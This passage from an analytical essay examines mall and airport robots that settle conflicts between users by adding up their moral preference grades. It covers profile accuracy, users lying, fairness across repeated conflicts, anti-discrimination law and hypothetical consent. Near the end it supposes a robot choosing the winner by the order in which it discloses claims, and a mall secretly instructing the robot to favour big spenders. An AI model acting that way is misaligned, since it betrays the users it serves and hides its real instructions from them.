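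Memon and colleagues also allow a robot to hand control back to its users, who may be more flexible in person than their profiles suggest. White and colleagues cite field experiments in which people turned away most queue-cutters who gave no justification, but were more likely to let in those who gave a good one. Bob's grades may favour Bob, but he might still agree to wait if Alice tells him that her child can't hold on much longer.

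Mutual deference needs much less help. Each user thinks the other should go first, so the robot can carry on with Alice, which saves a detour and doesn't override Bob's moral view. If there is time, it could ask Alice whether she would like to let Bob go first.

A second robot doesn't resolve a three-way cycle. If the two robots take Bob and Carol, Alice has to wait even though her grades and Carol's both put Alice ahead of Carol. Whoever is left out can make the same complaint about one of the other two. But one person can resolve the cycle by agreeing to wait. If Carol does, only Alice and Bob remain, and both of their profiles put Bob first.

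## Whether profiles are accurate and users honest

Every score so far depends on the assumption that Alice's and Bob's grades express what they value and that the facts they declare are true. Neither robot team has tested this, because both teams invented users whose grades were right by definition and who never lied.

Memon and colleagues concentrate on using profiles and leave the making of them to others.

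The most direct way to make a profile is to ask users to type in their grades, but they have probably never considered, for example, how many points crowd anxiety is worth in a mall. Defaults spare users the effort, but anyone who never changes them ends up with the designers' views. A few general questions might produce better defaults. In a study of fitness data, *Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society* (2022), generic questions were enough to sort users into groups and recommend privacy settings.

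Software can also learn from people's choices, and can pick each new question to get the most informative answer. How well this works depends on the designer's assumptions about moral preferences and on how much people's answers vary, according to *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024). A shopper who uses the robot twice a year would also give the software very little to learn from.

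### The Exosoul questionnaires

Some of the most relevant tests with real people come from Exosoul, a project at the University of L'Aquila, where RobEthiChor also originated. Exosoul aims to build software that acts for people in the digital world according to their moral preferences.

The project first tried to derive profiles from personality. Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues (2022), in *Exosoul*, gave 317 young people a questionnaire on traits such as honesty, conscientiousness and narcissism, and their general approach to ethics. Clustering divided them into 210 "virtuous" and 107 "opportunist" people. The virtuous group reported fewer privacy violations, less copyright infringement and more caution online.

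These differences are too small to predict what a particular person will do. The published statistics imply that group membership accounts for about 8% of the variation in reported privacy violations, 9% for copyright infringement and 2% for caution. With four groups instead of two, three did not differ in reported privacy violations.

A year later, the project dropped this approach because it predicted behaviour poorly. *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World* (Alfieri, Donati and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with 13 everyday situations. In one, the ticket machine at a post office breaks down and a clerk starts writing numbers by hand. Participants say whether they would stop to help, then rate from 1 to 5 how much four things influenced their choice: the consequences for others, the consequences for themselves, their personal experiences, and respect for the law.

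The 88 people who finished the questionnaire took 26 minutes on average, which is a long time for a user with a simple request, such as finding a bathroom. One of the four grades, personal experience, was also nearly useless, because it averaged above 4 both among people who would warn an acquaintance about a damaging lie and among those who wouldn't. Another situation, about taking fruit from a private park, was meant to bring out respect for the law. Among the 76 people who would leave the fruit alone, respect for the law averaged 4.04 and personal experience 4.01, so it is hard to tell which mattered. The researchers planned to replace the personal experience question with two more specific ones.

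Donati, Assadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions*, then worked on turning such answers into dispositions. Some answers don't seem to fit the reasons people give for them. If someone would help the clerk but rates the consequences for others as 1, the researchers would discard the answer rather than infer that the person is altruistic. They assign this filtering to an "oracle", a function they assume exists but have not built. The oracle could easily discard too many answers, since a person may help because they once did the clerk's job.

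Donati and colleagues also want to apply each preference to every situation that tests the same considerations. Someone who would help in the post office would then count as helpful in many other places. This is risky because their project had just found that general labels are poor guides to specific actions. None of these studies measured what people did, so they compare answers with other answers.

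### Answers that change within days

Even a perfect questionnaire records only what someone thinks on the day they fill it in. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and asked them again about a week later. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed, by 1.9 points on average, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. Changes of this size could alter many of the robot's decisions in the earlier examples, which depended on a single point.

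Choosing which of two patients should get a kidney is closer to the robot's problem. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between the same pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 participants, people were at least 99% consistent on the easy cases. On three controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. They were least consistent when their other choices implied that they saw the two patients as nearly equal. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, because people took longer over the unusual answers than their usual ones.

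Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people through at least three sessions and trained models to predict each person's choices. With one common method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. The models also tended to get worse over time for the least stable group. Some participants came to rely on fewer considerations, which could mean they had worked out what mattered to them or were just tired. A machine should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but choices alone don't show which kind has occurred.

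The same study compared what people said had influenced them with what their choices implied. The gap was largest among the most consistent participants, though the difference between groups was only just statistically significant. These participants based their decisions on few features of the patients but reported that several others were important. If mall users do the same, a robot that adds up their stated grades will award points for things that hardly affect whom they would choose.

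Wording may also affect the grades users give. A user might grade "let elderly people go first" higher than "make younger people wait for elderly people", although the policy is the same. Joshua May argues that such framing changes only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly, but McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) criticise his estimates in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing could alter the strength of a moral intuition even if people reach the same verdict. Grades record that strength, so even slight changes may be enough to affect a robot's decision.

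### Treating a ranking as a measurement

Suppose Alice's grades do capture her order of priorities. The robot still uses them for more than an order when it adds them up. The table shows her original grades next to a second set that puts the six dispositions in exactly the same order:

| Give precedence to | Alice's grade | Same order, other grades |
|---|---|---|
| people with health conditions | 5 | 5 |
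| people with a small child | 4 | 4 |
| people in urgency | 3 | 2 |
| people with crowd anxiety | 3 | 2 |
| elderly people | 2 | 1 |
| disabled people | 2 | 1 |

With the first set, an elderly person with crowd anxiety scores 2 + 3 = 5 and goes ahead of someone with a small child, who scores 4. With the second set, the elderly person scores 1 + 2 = 3 and has to wait. Under Reichert and colleagues' formal definition, the two sets are the same profile because only the order counts.

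Donati and colleagues treat answers from 1 to 5 as an interval scale, on which every step is the same size. Even if that is right, it doesn't justify adding the grades. An interval scale has no true zero, which is why 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Adding the same number of points to every grade keeps the steps equal, but in an earlier example it made Bob give way, because Alice's claim rested on more conditions than his and so gained more points. For the sum to make sense, a 4 has to mean twice as much as a 2, and two conditions together have to matter exactly as much as their grades combined.

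Each condition a user declares to the mall robot adds at least one point to the score of their claim. Suppose Bob has a bad hip and truthfully declares that he is elderly, is disabled and has a health condition. By Alice's grades, he scores 2 + 2 + 5 = 9 against her 7, and the robot leaves her for him. If the designers had combined disability and health into one entry with a grade of 5, Bob would score 7 with the same hip, and Alice would keep the robot.

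Reichert and colleagues accept that designers may build their own ethical beliefs into the list of dispositions, and they recommend involving ethicists or user groups in drawing it up. That might produce a better list, but its length would still affect who wins.

### Rough grades under the user's control

Defenders of profiles can reply that the grades only need to be good enough. A rough grade that Alice chose may well represent her better than a precise one the mall chose for her. Reichert and colleagues don't claim to have found universally correct values, and stress that users keep control over their own dispositions. Memon and colleagues treat preferences as soft constraints, not vetoes, and point out that a machine has to encode values somehow before it can reason with them.

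Rough numbers are also adequate when the result isn't close. In the original example, the grades favour Alice by 7 to 2. Even if all three relevant grades shifted by a point in Bob's favour, she would still lead by 5 to 3. The kidney studies partly support this reply, since people changed their answers mainly on close cases. A cautious designer could treat small margins as ties, but would then have to settle more conflicts by the default rule.

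User control is a limited defence against inaccurate profiles. Alice can correct a grade only if she notices that it produced a bad decision, and showing her the full calculation would reveal facts about Bob that the robot has to keep from her. Bob is in a worse position because Alice's grades largely decide his case.

### A false claim that works

Now suppose that Alice's profile is accurate and Bob is dishonest. He hides his age and falsely claims to have a health condition and to be in a hurry. He is interrupting Alice, so the robot makes the first offer for him:

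| Offer | Judged by | Score of the offer | Score of the receiver's own claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob first, because of his health | Alice's grades | 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 | rejected |
| Alice first, because she has a small child | Bob's grades | 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | rejected |
| Bob first, because of his health and his hurry | Alice's grades | 5 + 3 = 8 | 7 | accepted |

The robot leaves Alice and takes Bob to the pharmacy. If Bob had been honest, she would have kept it.

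The lie succeeds partly because of the order of the offers. By Bob's grades, Alice's full claim scores 8 against his 6, so his side would have given way if the robot had mentioned her hurry in time. Bob's claim scores higher than hers by Alice's grades, and he wins because his side went first. If he had also admitted his age, his claim would have scored 10 under either profile, ahead of Alice's 7 by her grades and 8 by his, and the order would not have mattered. Bob would therefore do better to tell the truth about his age and lie about the rest.

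Bob can't see Alice's grades, but he doesn't need them to inflate his own score. Every condition raises it, so if he is dishonest, he can tick every box that nobody can check.

Users can also lie about their grades. Alice could give a 5 to small children and urgency and a 1 to everything else. Her claim would then score 10, and her side would give way only to someone who shared both her conditions and had at least one more. She would almost always keep the robot. If everybody filled in their profile this way, most negotiations would deadlock and the robot would serve people in order of arrival.

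### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Voting theorists have studied this kind of dishonesty for decades. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards a false ballot. For example, someone whose favourite candidate has no chance may do better by voting for their second choice. The theorem covers any rule that meets these conditions:

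- It picks a single winner and leaves nothing to chance.
- At least three options can win.
- Voters may rank the options in any order.

Any such rule either always picks the same voter's favourite or is open to manipulation, meaning that in at least one situation somebody can get a result they like better by misreporting their ranking.

The theorem does not apply to the choice between Alice and Bob, because there are only two options. In a majority vote between two options, voting against the one you prefer can never help you. The theorem becomes relevant when there is a third option, for example if Carol also wants the robot or the robot could fetch a guard. Using grades and offers instead of ballots doesn't avoid the problem, because Gibbard proved a more general version that covers any procedure with fixed rules. Neither version shows how often manipulation would benefit a user, or whether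 a user who can't see the other profiles could work out how to do it.

The theorem also applies only partly to the robot. It is about false rankings, whereas Bob lied about his health, which a doctor could check. Nobody can check whether his grade for elderly people is sincere. The theorem also assumes that people report which outcome they want, but a profile contains their moral views, and Alice may want the robot even if she believes that Bob should have it.

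If two users each care only about getting the robot, the only rules that never reward lying about grades are those that ignore both profiles, such as a queue. If Alice's grades can affect who gets the robot, then in some situation she gets it by reporting one set of grades and loses it by reporting another. When the losing set is her honest one, she gains by lying. The same is true of Bob. Adding scores, multiplying them and negotiating can therefore all reward lying.

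The method therefore needs users who care about more than their own errands. Many people do let others go first, and Reichert and colleagues explicitly assume a cooperative environment. But even well-meaning users could have a reason to exaggerate. In one of the earlier examples of mutual deference, Alice kept the robot although her grades favoured Bob, because the robot disclosed his health condition before his age. If she had raised her grade for health conditions from 1 to 4, her side would have accepted immediately and Bob would have gone first, as she thought he should.

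### Checking, punishing and discounting claims

The most direct remedy is to check the facts. Reichert and colleagues' robot already does this for some emergencies, for example by scanning a boarding pass, which works well at an airport because every passenger has one. Checking is harder in a mall. The robot's camera can probably see a small child, and registration could confirm someone's age, but verifying a health condition requires medical evidence, and no document proves that a person is in a hurry or feels anxious in crowds. If the mall counted only what it could verify, it would reject Bob's lie, but also true claims that people couldn't prove.

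Verification also does nothing about false grades, because there is no outside fact to compare them with.

Penalties could deter some of the lies that checks don't prevent. Suppose a false claim saves Bob ten minutes and the mall catches one such claim in twenty. He gains 9.5 minutes per lie on average, so the penalty has to be worse for him than losing 190 minutes, perhaps a ban from using the robot for several months. The mall would need to be very sure that someone had lied before imposing such a penalty, since it would sometimes punish honest people who couldn't prove their claims. It would also need to keep records, whereas Reichert and colleagues' robot deletes users' data after the negotiation or the errand.

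The robot could also estimate how likely each unverified claim is to be true, an option Reichert and colleagues leave to future work. The simplest version would multiply each grade by that probability. Suppose the robot can see Alice's child and considers every other claim 60% likely. By Alice's grades, Bob's two false claims are then worth 0.6 × (5 + 3) = 4.8 and her own total is 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8, so she no longer gives way.

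The discount reduces the value of each lie, but Bob can make up for that with a third, claiming crowd anxiety, which brings him to 6.6. The discount also penalizes honest users. If Bob really were ill and in a hurry, he would lose to Alice because of it. Reichert and colleagues also suggest adjusting the robot's trust in users over time, which might distinguish honest users from dishonest ones. But the robot would need a record of each user's past behavior, and a first-time visitor would have none.

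### The cost of keeping facts private

Some people with a strong claim don't want to explain it to a robot. They can withhold a condition, but this weakens their claim. Suppose Bob is elderly and really does have a health condition and crowd anxiety. If he declares all three, he scores 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 by Alice's grades and goes first. If he mentions only his age, he scores 2 and Alice goes first. If he were well, he could go ahead of her by falsely declaring the conditions.

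The burden of declaring a condition falls mainly on people whose conditions are embarrassing or stigmatized. Stricter checks would add to it by requiring evidence too. A mall could reduce the problem by having someone check the evidence once, at registration, and giving the robot only a general label such as "confirmed medical need". The label would also stop a bad hip from counting twice, as both a disability and a health condition. But Bob would still have to show somebody his medical papers, and he may prefer to wait rather than do that.

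## Whether the outcomes are fair

Even if every profile were accurate and nobody lied, the robot could still make the same person wait every week or neglect people who have no profile. Some people would also object to any machine that ranks them by age, disability or health, however carefully it does so.

### When one person keeps giving way

Suppose Alice and Bob both use the mall often, and their requests for the robot conflict ten times. Each interrupts the other five times. Alice always has her small child with her, and Bob is elderly. She grades small children 3 and elderly people 4, while he grades them 2 and 5. Both profiles put Bob first, so he gets the robot all ten times.

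If Alice had given small children a 5, each profile would have favoured its owner. The default rule would then have decided every conflict, and each of them would have got the robot five times. This table shows how often Alice gets it, depending on whose claim each of them grades higher:

| | Bob grades his own claim higher | Bob grades Alice's claim higher |
|---|---|---|
| Alice grades her own claim higher | 5 | 10 |
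| Alice grades Bob's claim higher | 0 | 5 |

Whatever Bob's grades are, Alice gets the robot five more times by putting her own claim first.

Alice may have a complaint even though the robot acts on her own belief that elderly people should go before parents. Her grades cover only a single conflict, and she may well think that Bob should usually go first but that, after nine waits, it is her turn.

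The result looks worse when we compare Alice with Dana, who has a child of the same age but gives small children a 5. Dana gets the robot in half of her conflicts with Bob, while Alice never does. Their needs are identical, and the robot treats them differently only because Alice is more considerate. The robot that Reichert and colleagues designed can't correct this because it deletes users' data and so has no record of who gave way last time.

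### Taking turns

The simplest remedy is to give priority to the person who has gone first fewer times, which would give Alice and Bob the robot five times each. In *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, Chandra and Navneet (2025) consulted people about AgoraNest, a household assistant, and children asked for fair turn-taking. One adult complained that the AI always answered their wife first, and suggested a log of whom it helps first "so we all get a turn".

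Such a log means keeping data that the mall robot now deletes. Turn-taking also ignores how much the robot matters to each person that day. If it is Alice's turn, Bob has to wait even if he needs his medicine within ten minutes. A newcomer who has never gone first would get priority over every regular customer, so regulars would have a reason to register again under a new name.

### Credits for giving way

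Credits are meant to preserve turn-taking while allowing for urgency. Researchers call one version "karma". According to *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), people acquire karma only by yielding the resource to someone else, so the rich have no advantage. American food banks already use a similar system. They bid "shares" for donated food, and at the end of each day the system redistributes the shares they spent.

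In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on 400 people in the United States, recruited online and divided into groups of 20. Everyone started with 9 credits. In each of 50 rounds, the software paired people at random and told each of them privately how many points winning would be worth. The higher bidder won the points and gave up the credits they had bid. The software then shared out all the surrendered credits equally. In one version, winning was worth 5 points half the time and 1 point otherwise. In the other, it was worth 9 points a quarter of the time and 1 point otherwise.

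About 90% of participants did better than they would have on average if a coin had decided each round. The median gain was about 11% in the first half of the game and 12% in the second. Always serving the person with more at stake would have raised the average much more, by a third in the first version and by half in the second. Many people wasted credits by bidding too much when little was at stake. In the researchers' simulations, strict turn-taking did about as well as chance.

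Most of the people who lost out had stopped taking part, and the software bid zero for them. The same could happen to shoppers who find the credits confusing, and the mall's neediest customers may be among them.

A more serious problem is that everyone in the experiment was equally likely to have an urgent round. Saving credits for a bad day works well under that condition, but credits handle lasting differences in need badly. Someone in constant pain has a bad day every day, and would run out of credits while healthy shoppers were still saving theirs.

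*Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) studies people who pool resources such as computing time. In its example, three people each contribute one unit per round for three rounds. Two of them want 2 units in every round, while the third wants nothing until the last round and then wants 6. A common rule ignores past rounds and divides each round's units as evenly as demand allows. It gives the first two people 4 units each and the third only 1, although all three wanted 6 in total. Under the paper's definition of credit fairness, the third person would have priority over the units they had lent, so they would receive all 3 units in the last round and everyone would end up with 3.

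Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule of this kind can also avoid all waste, treat users the same regardless of who they are, and ensure that nobody ever gains by lying. Under their own rule, users can sometimes gain by lying, but never in the same round as the lie. In the mall, Bob could ask for the robot on days when he doesn't need it, give it up, and save the credit for later. The model also assumes that each person owns a fixed share of what they are dividing. Shoppers don't own the robot, so the mall would first have to decide how large a share each of them is entitled to.

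Designers could add a small credit for waiting to the negotiation. Suppose each wait adds one point to a user's next claim, under both profiles, until that user goes first again. After one wait, Alice's claim scores 4 by her own grades, the same as Bob's, so she no longer gives way. After four waits, her claim scores 6 to his 5 by Bob's grades, so his side gives way. She would therefore never wait more than four times in a row. But the designers would have to decide how many points a wait is worth, and Bob might object that his views about old age shouldn't count for less because Alice was generous last week.

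### Drawing lots

A lottery doesn't require a record of past decisions. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, argues that when people have equal claims to something only one can have, giving each an equal chance is a substitute for giving each an equal share. A lottery also keeps out unjust influences, which he counts as an advantage over an auction.

He thinks this can be a reason to draw lots deliberately when a "natural" lottery may be biased. First come, first served is a natural lottery, and it is probably biased in a mall, because if Bob walks slowly, he will often reach the robot second. Tossing a coin would remove that disadvantage, although the robot would sometimes have to abandon an errand halfway. People may also dislike the idea. There was considerable public outcry when schools in England began to allocate places by lottery.

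Lotteries can also allow for unequal claims. The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016) explains that when people compete for a single indivisible thing, this means giving each person a chance in proportion to the strength of their claim. Alice would then get the robot some of the time instead of never.

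It is hard to say what Alice's chance should be. She grades her own claim 3 and Bob's 4, which would give her three chances in seven. He grades them 2 and 5, which would give her two in seven. Adding the grades gives her five in fourteen, but this works only if one person's points are worth the same as another's. A weighted lottery would also sometimes send the robot to Alice when she and Bob both believe that he should have it. Drawing lots makes more sense in a deadlock, because there is no agreed ranking to overrule.

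### People without a profile

The mall robot serves only registered customers, so anyone who declines to register gets no help. A mall could open the service to everyone, but the robot's designers would then have to decide what it should assume about people it has no information about.

Suppose Erik hasn't registered, and the robot gives him a profile with no grades or conditions. Every claim scores zero by his grades, and his own claim scores zero by everyone else's. A zero isn't enough for acceptance, so all his negotiations fail and the robot serves him in order of arrival. He does much better than Alice against Bob.

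If the robot fills in Erik's missing grades with a default of 3 but still has no conditions for him, Alice's child scores 3 by his grades and his own claim scores zero, so he gives way. He would also give way to anybody who had declared any condition. A small programming choice therefore determines whether keeping his medical details private does Erik no harm or makes him give way in nearly every conflict. Using the default would also put pressure on people to hand over medical details. When a company relies on consent to use health data, EU data protection law requires that the consent be freely given, which is doubtful if people who refuse always have to wait.

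Robots can get in the way of bystanders who never asked for one. At the airport, two robots may agree on which wheelchair takes the elevator first while a passenger without a robot waits for it too. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) showed 335 people online a delivery robot that needed a small elevator at the same time as them. The robot either asked politely or gave a command, and then either went in first or waited for the next ride. People accepted it less when it went first or gave a command, though a polite request worked better if the researchers had told them to expect an assertive robot. People might be more patient with a robot helping a passenger in a wheelchair than with a delivery robot, but the passenger without a robot would still have no say in who goes first.

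Where someone stands can also affect how a robot treats them. In *Beyond Attention* (Arlinghaus, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a robot called Ameca led group interviews with 35 people. The attention each person got depended mainly on their position in the room, while gender and height had no significant effect. People began to feel left out only once the imbalance passed a threshold, so a robot could neglect someone for a while before they noticed.

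Children are usually too young to register for themselves. In the mall, Alice's child matters only as a condition in Alice's favour, and a twelve-year-old who came alone would be given no weight. AgoraNest gives children their own accounts and recognises their voices. This addresses a complaint from one child in the study that the AI "only listened to my dad and ignored my ideas" when the family was planning a film night. But to have an equal say, a child has to accept being monitored by the app, which sends parents a report on the child's use at nine every evening and alerts them when the child asks about certain sensitive topics.

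### Ranking by age, disability and health

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. The rule on unavoidable accidents strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids setting one victim off against another, though under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In 2021, Germany added a similar ban on weighing people by personal characteristics to its road traffic law.

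If applied to the mall robot, the same rule would exclude old age, disability, health conditions and crowd anxiety from Alice's profile, leaving only the entries for small children and urgency.

But the reason for the German rule doesn't apply well here. A car that spared the younger of two pedestrians would be treating one life as worth more than another. A robot that takes Bob first because he is elderly uses his age only as evidence that waiting is harder for him, much as bus passengers do when they give up a seat to an older person.

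Equality law in several countries allows this kind of help. Britain's Equality Act 2010 bans businesses from discriminating against customers on grounds including age and disability, but a business may treat disabled people more favourably than others and must make reasonable adjustments for them. It may treat people differently by age if that is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. So a British mall could let disabled people go first, and could do the same for elderly people if that met this test. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act likewise doesn't let people without a disability sue over favourable treatment of a disabled person.

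European law goes further at airports. A 2006 regulation requires them to provide free assistance to passengers whose mobility is reduced by disability or age. Help for these passengers therefore can't depend on how generously other passengers fill in their profiles, though the regulation doesn't settle who takes the elevator first.

Hospitals are closer to the German case when lives are at stake. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US health department's civil rights office warned hospitals not to deny people treatment because of stereotypes or judgements about their worth based on disability or age. Hospitals could still consider evidence about a particular patient's medical condition. A robot that only delivers blankets is more like the one in the mall, and could reasonably go to the sickest patient first.

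The case for putting greater need first is strongest when the machine assesses need directly. A 70-year-old who runs marathons can stand in line more easily than a 30-year-old with a bad back. Replacing "elderly people" in the profile with "people who find it hard to stand" would treat both people correctly and be easier to defend in law. But Bob would then have to disclose why he finds standing hard, whereas proving his age reveals very little.

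The grades also create a legal problem. Alice gives disabled people only a 2, so under her grades a shopper whose only condition is disability would lose to a parent with a small child. The mall provides the service, and a business generally can't excuse discrimination by pointing to its customers' preferences. If the robot regularly left disabled people waiting because other users graded them low, the mall might be breaking its duty to them. Some of what the robot papers treat as soft ethics may therefore belong to hard ethics, and an operator would be wise to set a minimum grade for disability.

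Hiding personal details from the machine is another option. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) tested how language models choose which of two people a delivery robot should serve first, given their profiles and maps of the routes. OpenAI's GPT-4o tended to favour people who complained less often, while its o1 model did the opposite. Both models are now old, but neither had a good reason to consider complaints. When the researchers filtered out personal information, waiting times became fairer. In a mall, the same filter would also hide Bob's trouble standing, so it suits parcel delivery better than helping people with needs like his.

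### What people judge fair

Few experiments have asked people how fair a robot's choices feel while it is making them. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024) had 40 people play a version of Space Invaders against a robot called Shutter. A second robot, Nao, could help either side. Each person played three two-minute games. Nao helped both players equally in the first. In the other two, it helped only one side for a minute, either early or late in the game, and helped both equally for the rest. The extra help went to the human player for half the participants and to Shutter for the other half.

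Participants then watched a recording of each game, which stopped three times so that they could say how far they agreed that Nao's support towards them was fair. They also rated the game as a whole. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 5:

| Nao's help | Start | Middle | End | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal early | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 | 1.60 |
| Unequal late | 2.82 | 3.28 | 1.82 | 1.63 |

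The game with equal help scored 3.48 overall. Ratings fell when the unequal help began, and a minute of equal help afterwards didn't significantly restore them. But Nao never made up for the earlier imbalance, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing so would have raised the ratings again.

Participants rated unequal help poorly, even though half of them gained from it. Across all three games, those who gained gave an average rating of 2.45 and those who lost out gave 1.96, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Bias accounted for 23.4% of the explanations for Nao's behaviour when Shutter got the extra help, but only 10.9% when the participant did.

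Neither player in this game needed help more than the other, so equal help was the obvious standard, whereas in the mall Bob may have a good reason to go first. Another difference is that the rival in the game was a robot. The equal game also always came first, so some of the drop may reflect boredom or disappointment with later games. Moore and colleagues' experiment on compromises included real differences in benefit, but its questions were about strangers and it involved no robot.

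Two studies by Carter and colleagues are closer to the mall case, because they looked at robots that interrupt one person's task to help someone else. As Reichert and colleagues summarise them, people accept the interruption more readily when they learn that it benefits another user, and the length of the detour also affects their opinion. This supports having the robot tell Alice that it is leaving to help someone, without revealing anything about Bob's health. The findings don't show that she would still accept this explanation after repeated interruptions.

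In the AgoraNest trial, Chandra and Navneet tested the assistant with 36 people from three families, who live together and so have the same conflicts repeatedly. The group included 8 children and 6 people over 65. In one test, set at midnight, a child wanted to play something noisy, one adult wanted to celebrate, another wanted quiet, and an older relative wanted everything switched off. The researchers report that the assistant answered all four considerately, though that doesn't settle whether the music stays on. They also report that rival systems that used a separate model for each person often produced nonsense.

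Users rated AgoraNest 4.2 out of 5 on average, but the ten questions behind this figure were about usability and how well the assistant helped, not fairness. The researchers published no matching score from users of the rival systems. Their separate fairness figures are inconsistent. The paper's abstract gives AgoraNest 90% against 85% for its rivals, while the introduction gives 82% against 61%. The researchers also acknowledge that their automated scoring was deliberately generous when the model acting as judge failed to give a usable score.

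An average can also hide someone who keeps giving way. If one person in each family had rated the assistant 1 because it always made them wait, and everyone else had rated it 4.5, the average would still have been 4.2.

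## Whether a simulated agreement binds anyone, and who answers for it

When the robot leaves Alice for Bob after a negotiation, it acts on an agreement that its software reached without her. The robot added up grades she typed in months ago, found that they put Bob ahead, and accepted his offer on her behalf. She may first hear of it when the robot turns round. Alice never agreed to this, so anyone who defends the decision has to explain why the robot may act as though she had.

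### Dworkin's objection to imagined contracts

Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own talents, tastes and ambitions, and he treated the answer as support for those principles. Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that people aren't bound by a contract they would have made but didn't, which he called "no contract at all".

In one of Dworkin's examples, two poker players notice in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in. The other is about to win, and the first tells him that he would have agreed to this before the game. That may be true, but Dworkin thinks it gives the second player no reason to throw the hand in beyond the real argument, which is that doing so is fair.

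In another example, a man would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday. Alice is in a similar position if she filled in her profile at home, before she had ever hurried through a mall with a small child who needed a bathroom.

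Dworkin thinks imagined consent matters in some cases. A doctor who gives an unconscious patient a blood transfusion can defend it by saying that the patient would have consented, because this consent shows what the patient wanted at that moment. The robot can rarely use this defence, since Alice is conscious and standing next to it. The same objection applies to some contractualists' proposal that language models simulate a bargain between people.

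### What registering commits users to

Defenders of the robot can reply that Alice actually agreed, when she registered, to let the robot settle conflicts by comparing profiles. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, distinguishes hypothetical consent from actual consent about hypothetical circumstances. Someone who promises to drive a friend to the airport if the friend's car isn't repaired in time has actually agreed, even if the lift turns out to be unnecessary. Alice likewise agreed in advance to what would happen if somebody interrupted. Dworkin himself accepts that an actual agreement on how to settle disputes is a powerful reason to settle them that way, even for someone who misjudged their own interests when they signed.

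This reply works only if Alice knew what she was accepting. Someone who ticks a box under several pages of terms probably doesn't know that the robot may leave her halfway, that her own grades largely decide whether it does, or that a deadlock favours whoever already has the robot. A mall could explain this with a few sentences and an example, but it would still have no agreement from people who never registered, such as Alice's child.

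Another reply is that the robot acts on Alice's own moral views, so it isn't imposing anyone else's. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) separates two concerns behind consent. These are sovereignty, roughly having the final say over your own affairs, and nonalienation, whether what happens to you fits your own deep commitments. He argues that hypothetical consent can answer the concern about alienation but not the one about sovereignty. If he is right, an accurate profile gives Alice less reason to feel that the decision is foreign to her, but it doesn't give her the final say.

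Even the more modest benefit requires deep commitments, and a grade that someone would change next week is not one. Holding a moral view is also different from consenting to something. For example, a woman who believes that people like her should give a tenth of their income to charity has not authorised her bank to send it.

The last reply is that the robot doesn't need to bind Alice. Stark describes someone who weeds your garden without asking and then demands $25 because you would have agreed to pay. The weeder has no right to the money. But Stark thinks actual consent is required only for enforcement, and that hypothetical consent can still show that a principle is justified. The robot only stops providing the mall's service. It doesn't take Alice's money or make her do anything, so a good justification may be enough, unless the mall promised her that the robot would finish the errand.

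Enoch sets out a difficulty for this reply, which he thinks defenders of hypothetical consent can sometimes overcome. If the patient would have consented because she wants to live, then her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion, and the imagined consent adds nothing. Similarly, if Alice would give way because standing is painful for Bob, his pain is the reason to help him. In the mall, the simulated agreement arguably adds a little, because people disagree about how much Bob's pain should count and the robot needs some way to choose. Alice's grades are evidence of what she could accept as reasonable.

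None of this helps in a deadlock, where neither side has accepted anything, even in simulation. The default rule's authority then depends entirely on what users agreed to when they registered and on whether the rule is fair.

The robot should therefore avoid telling Alice that she agreed. It could say "By the settings you gave us, he goes first," which is true and points her to settings she can correct. If there is time, the robot could get a real agreement in seconds by asking her whether it may help someone else first. But she may refuse just because she wants the robot, and the profiles were meant to keep that desire from deciding who goes first.

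### One machine for two people

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes the agent's central duty as loyalty, which means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns this and four related duties into checks on software that bargains for a person. The software must not accept terms worse than the principal's limit, exceed its authority, reveal the principal's secrets or make false claims, and it must pursue other remedies when the other side stonewalls.

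A robot can't fully perform these duties for Alice and Bob at once, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. It also has access to both sides' limits. In one of the earlier examples, each profile favoured the other person, and the winner depended on whether the robot disclosed Bob's age or his health condition first. A machine that holds both profiles could work out in advance which order leads to which result, and so choose the winner.

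The mall is a third party with its own interests. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that a company can secretly give an agent instructions that conflict with the user's, which would breach a human agent's duty of loyalty. A mall could tell its robot to favour shoppers who spend more without Alice or Bob finding out.

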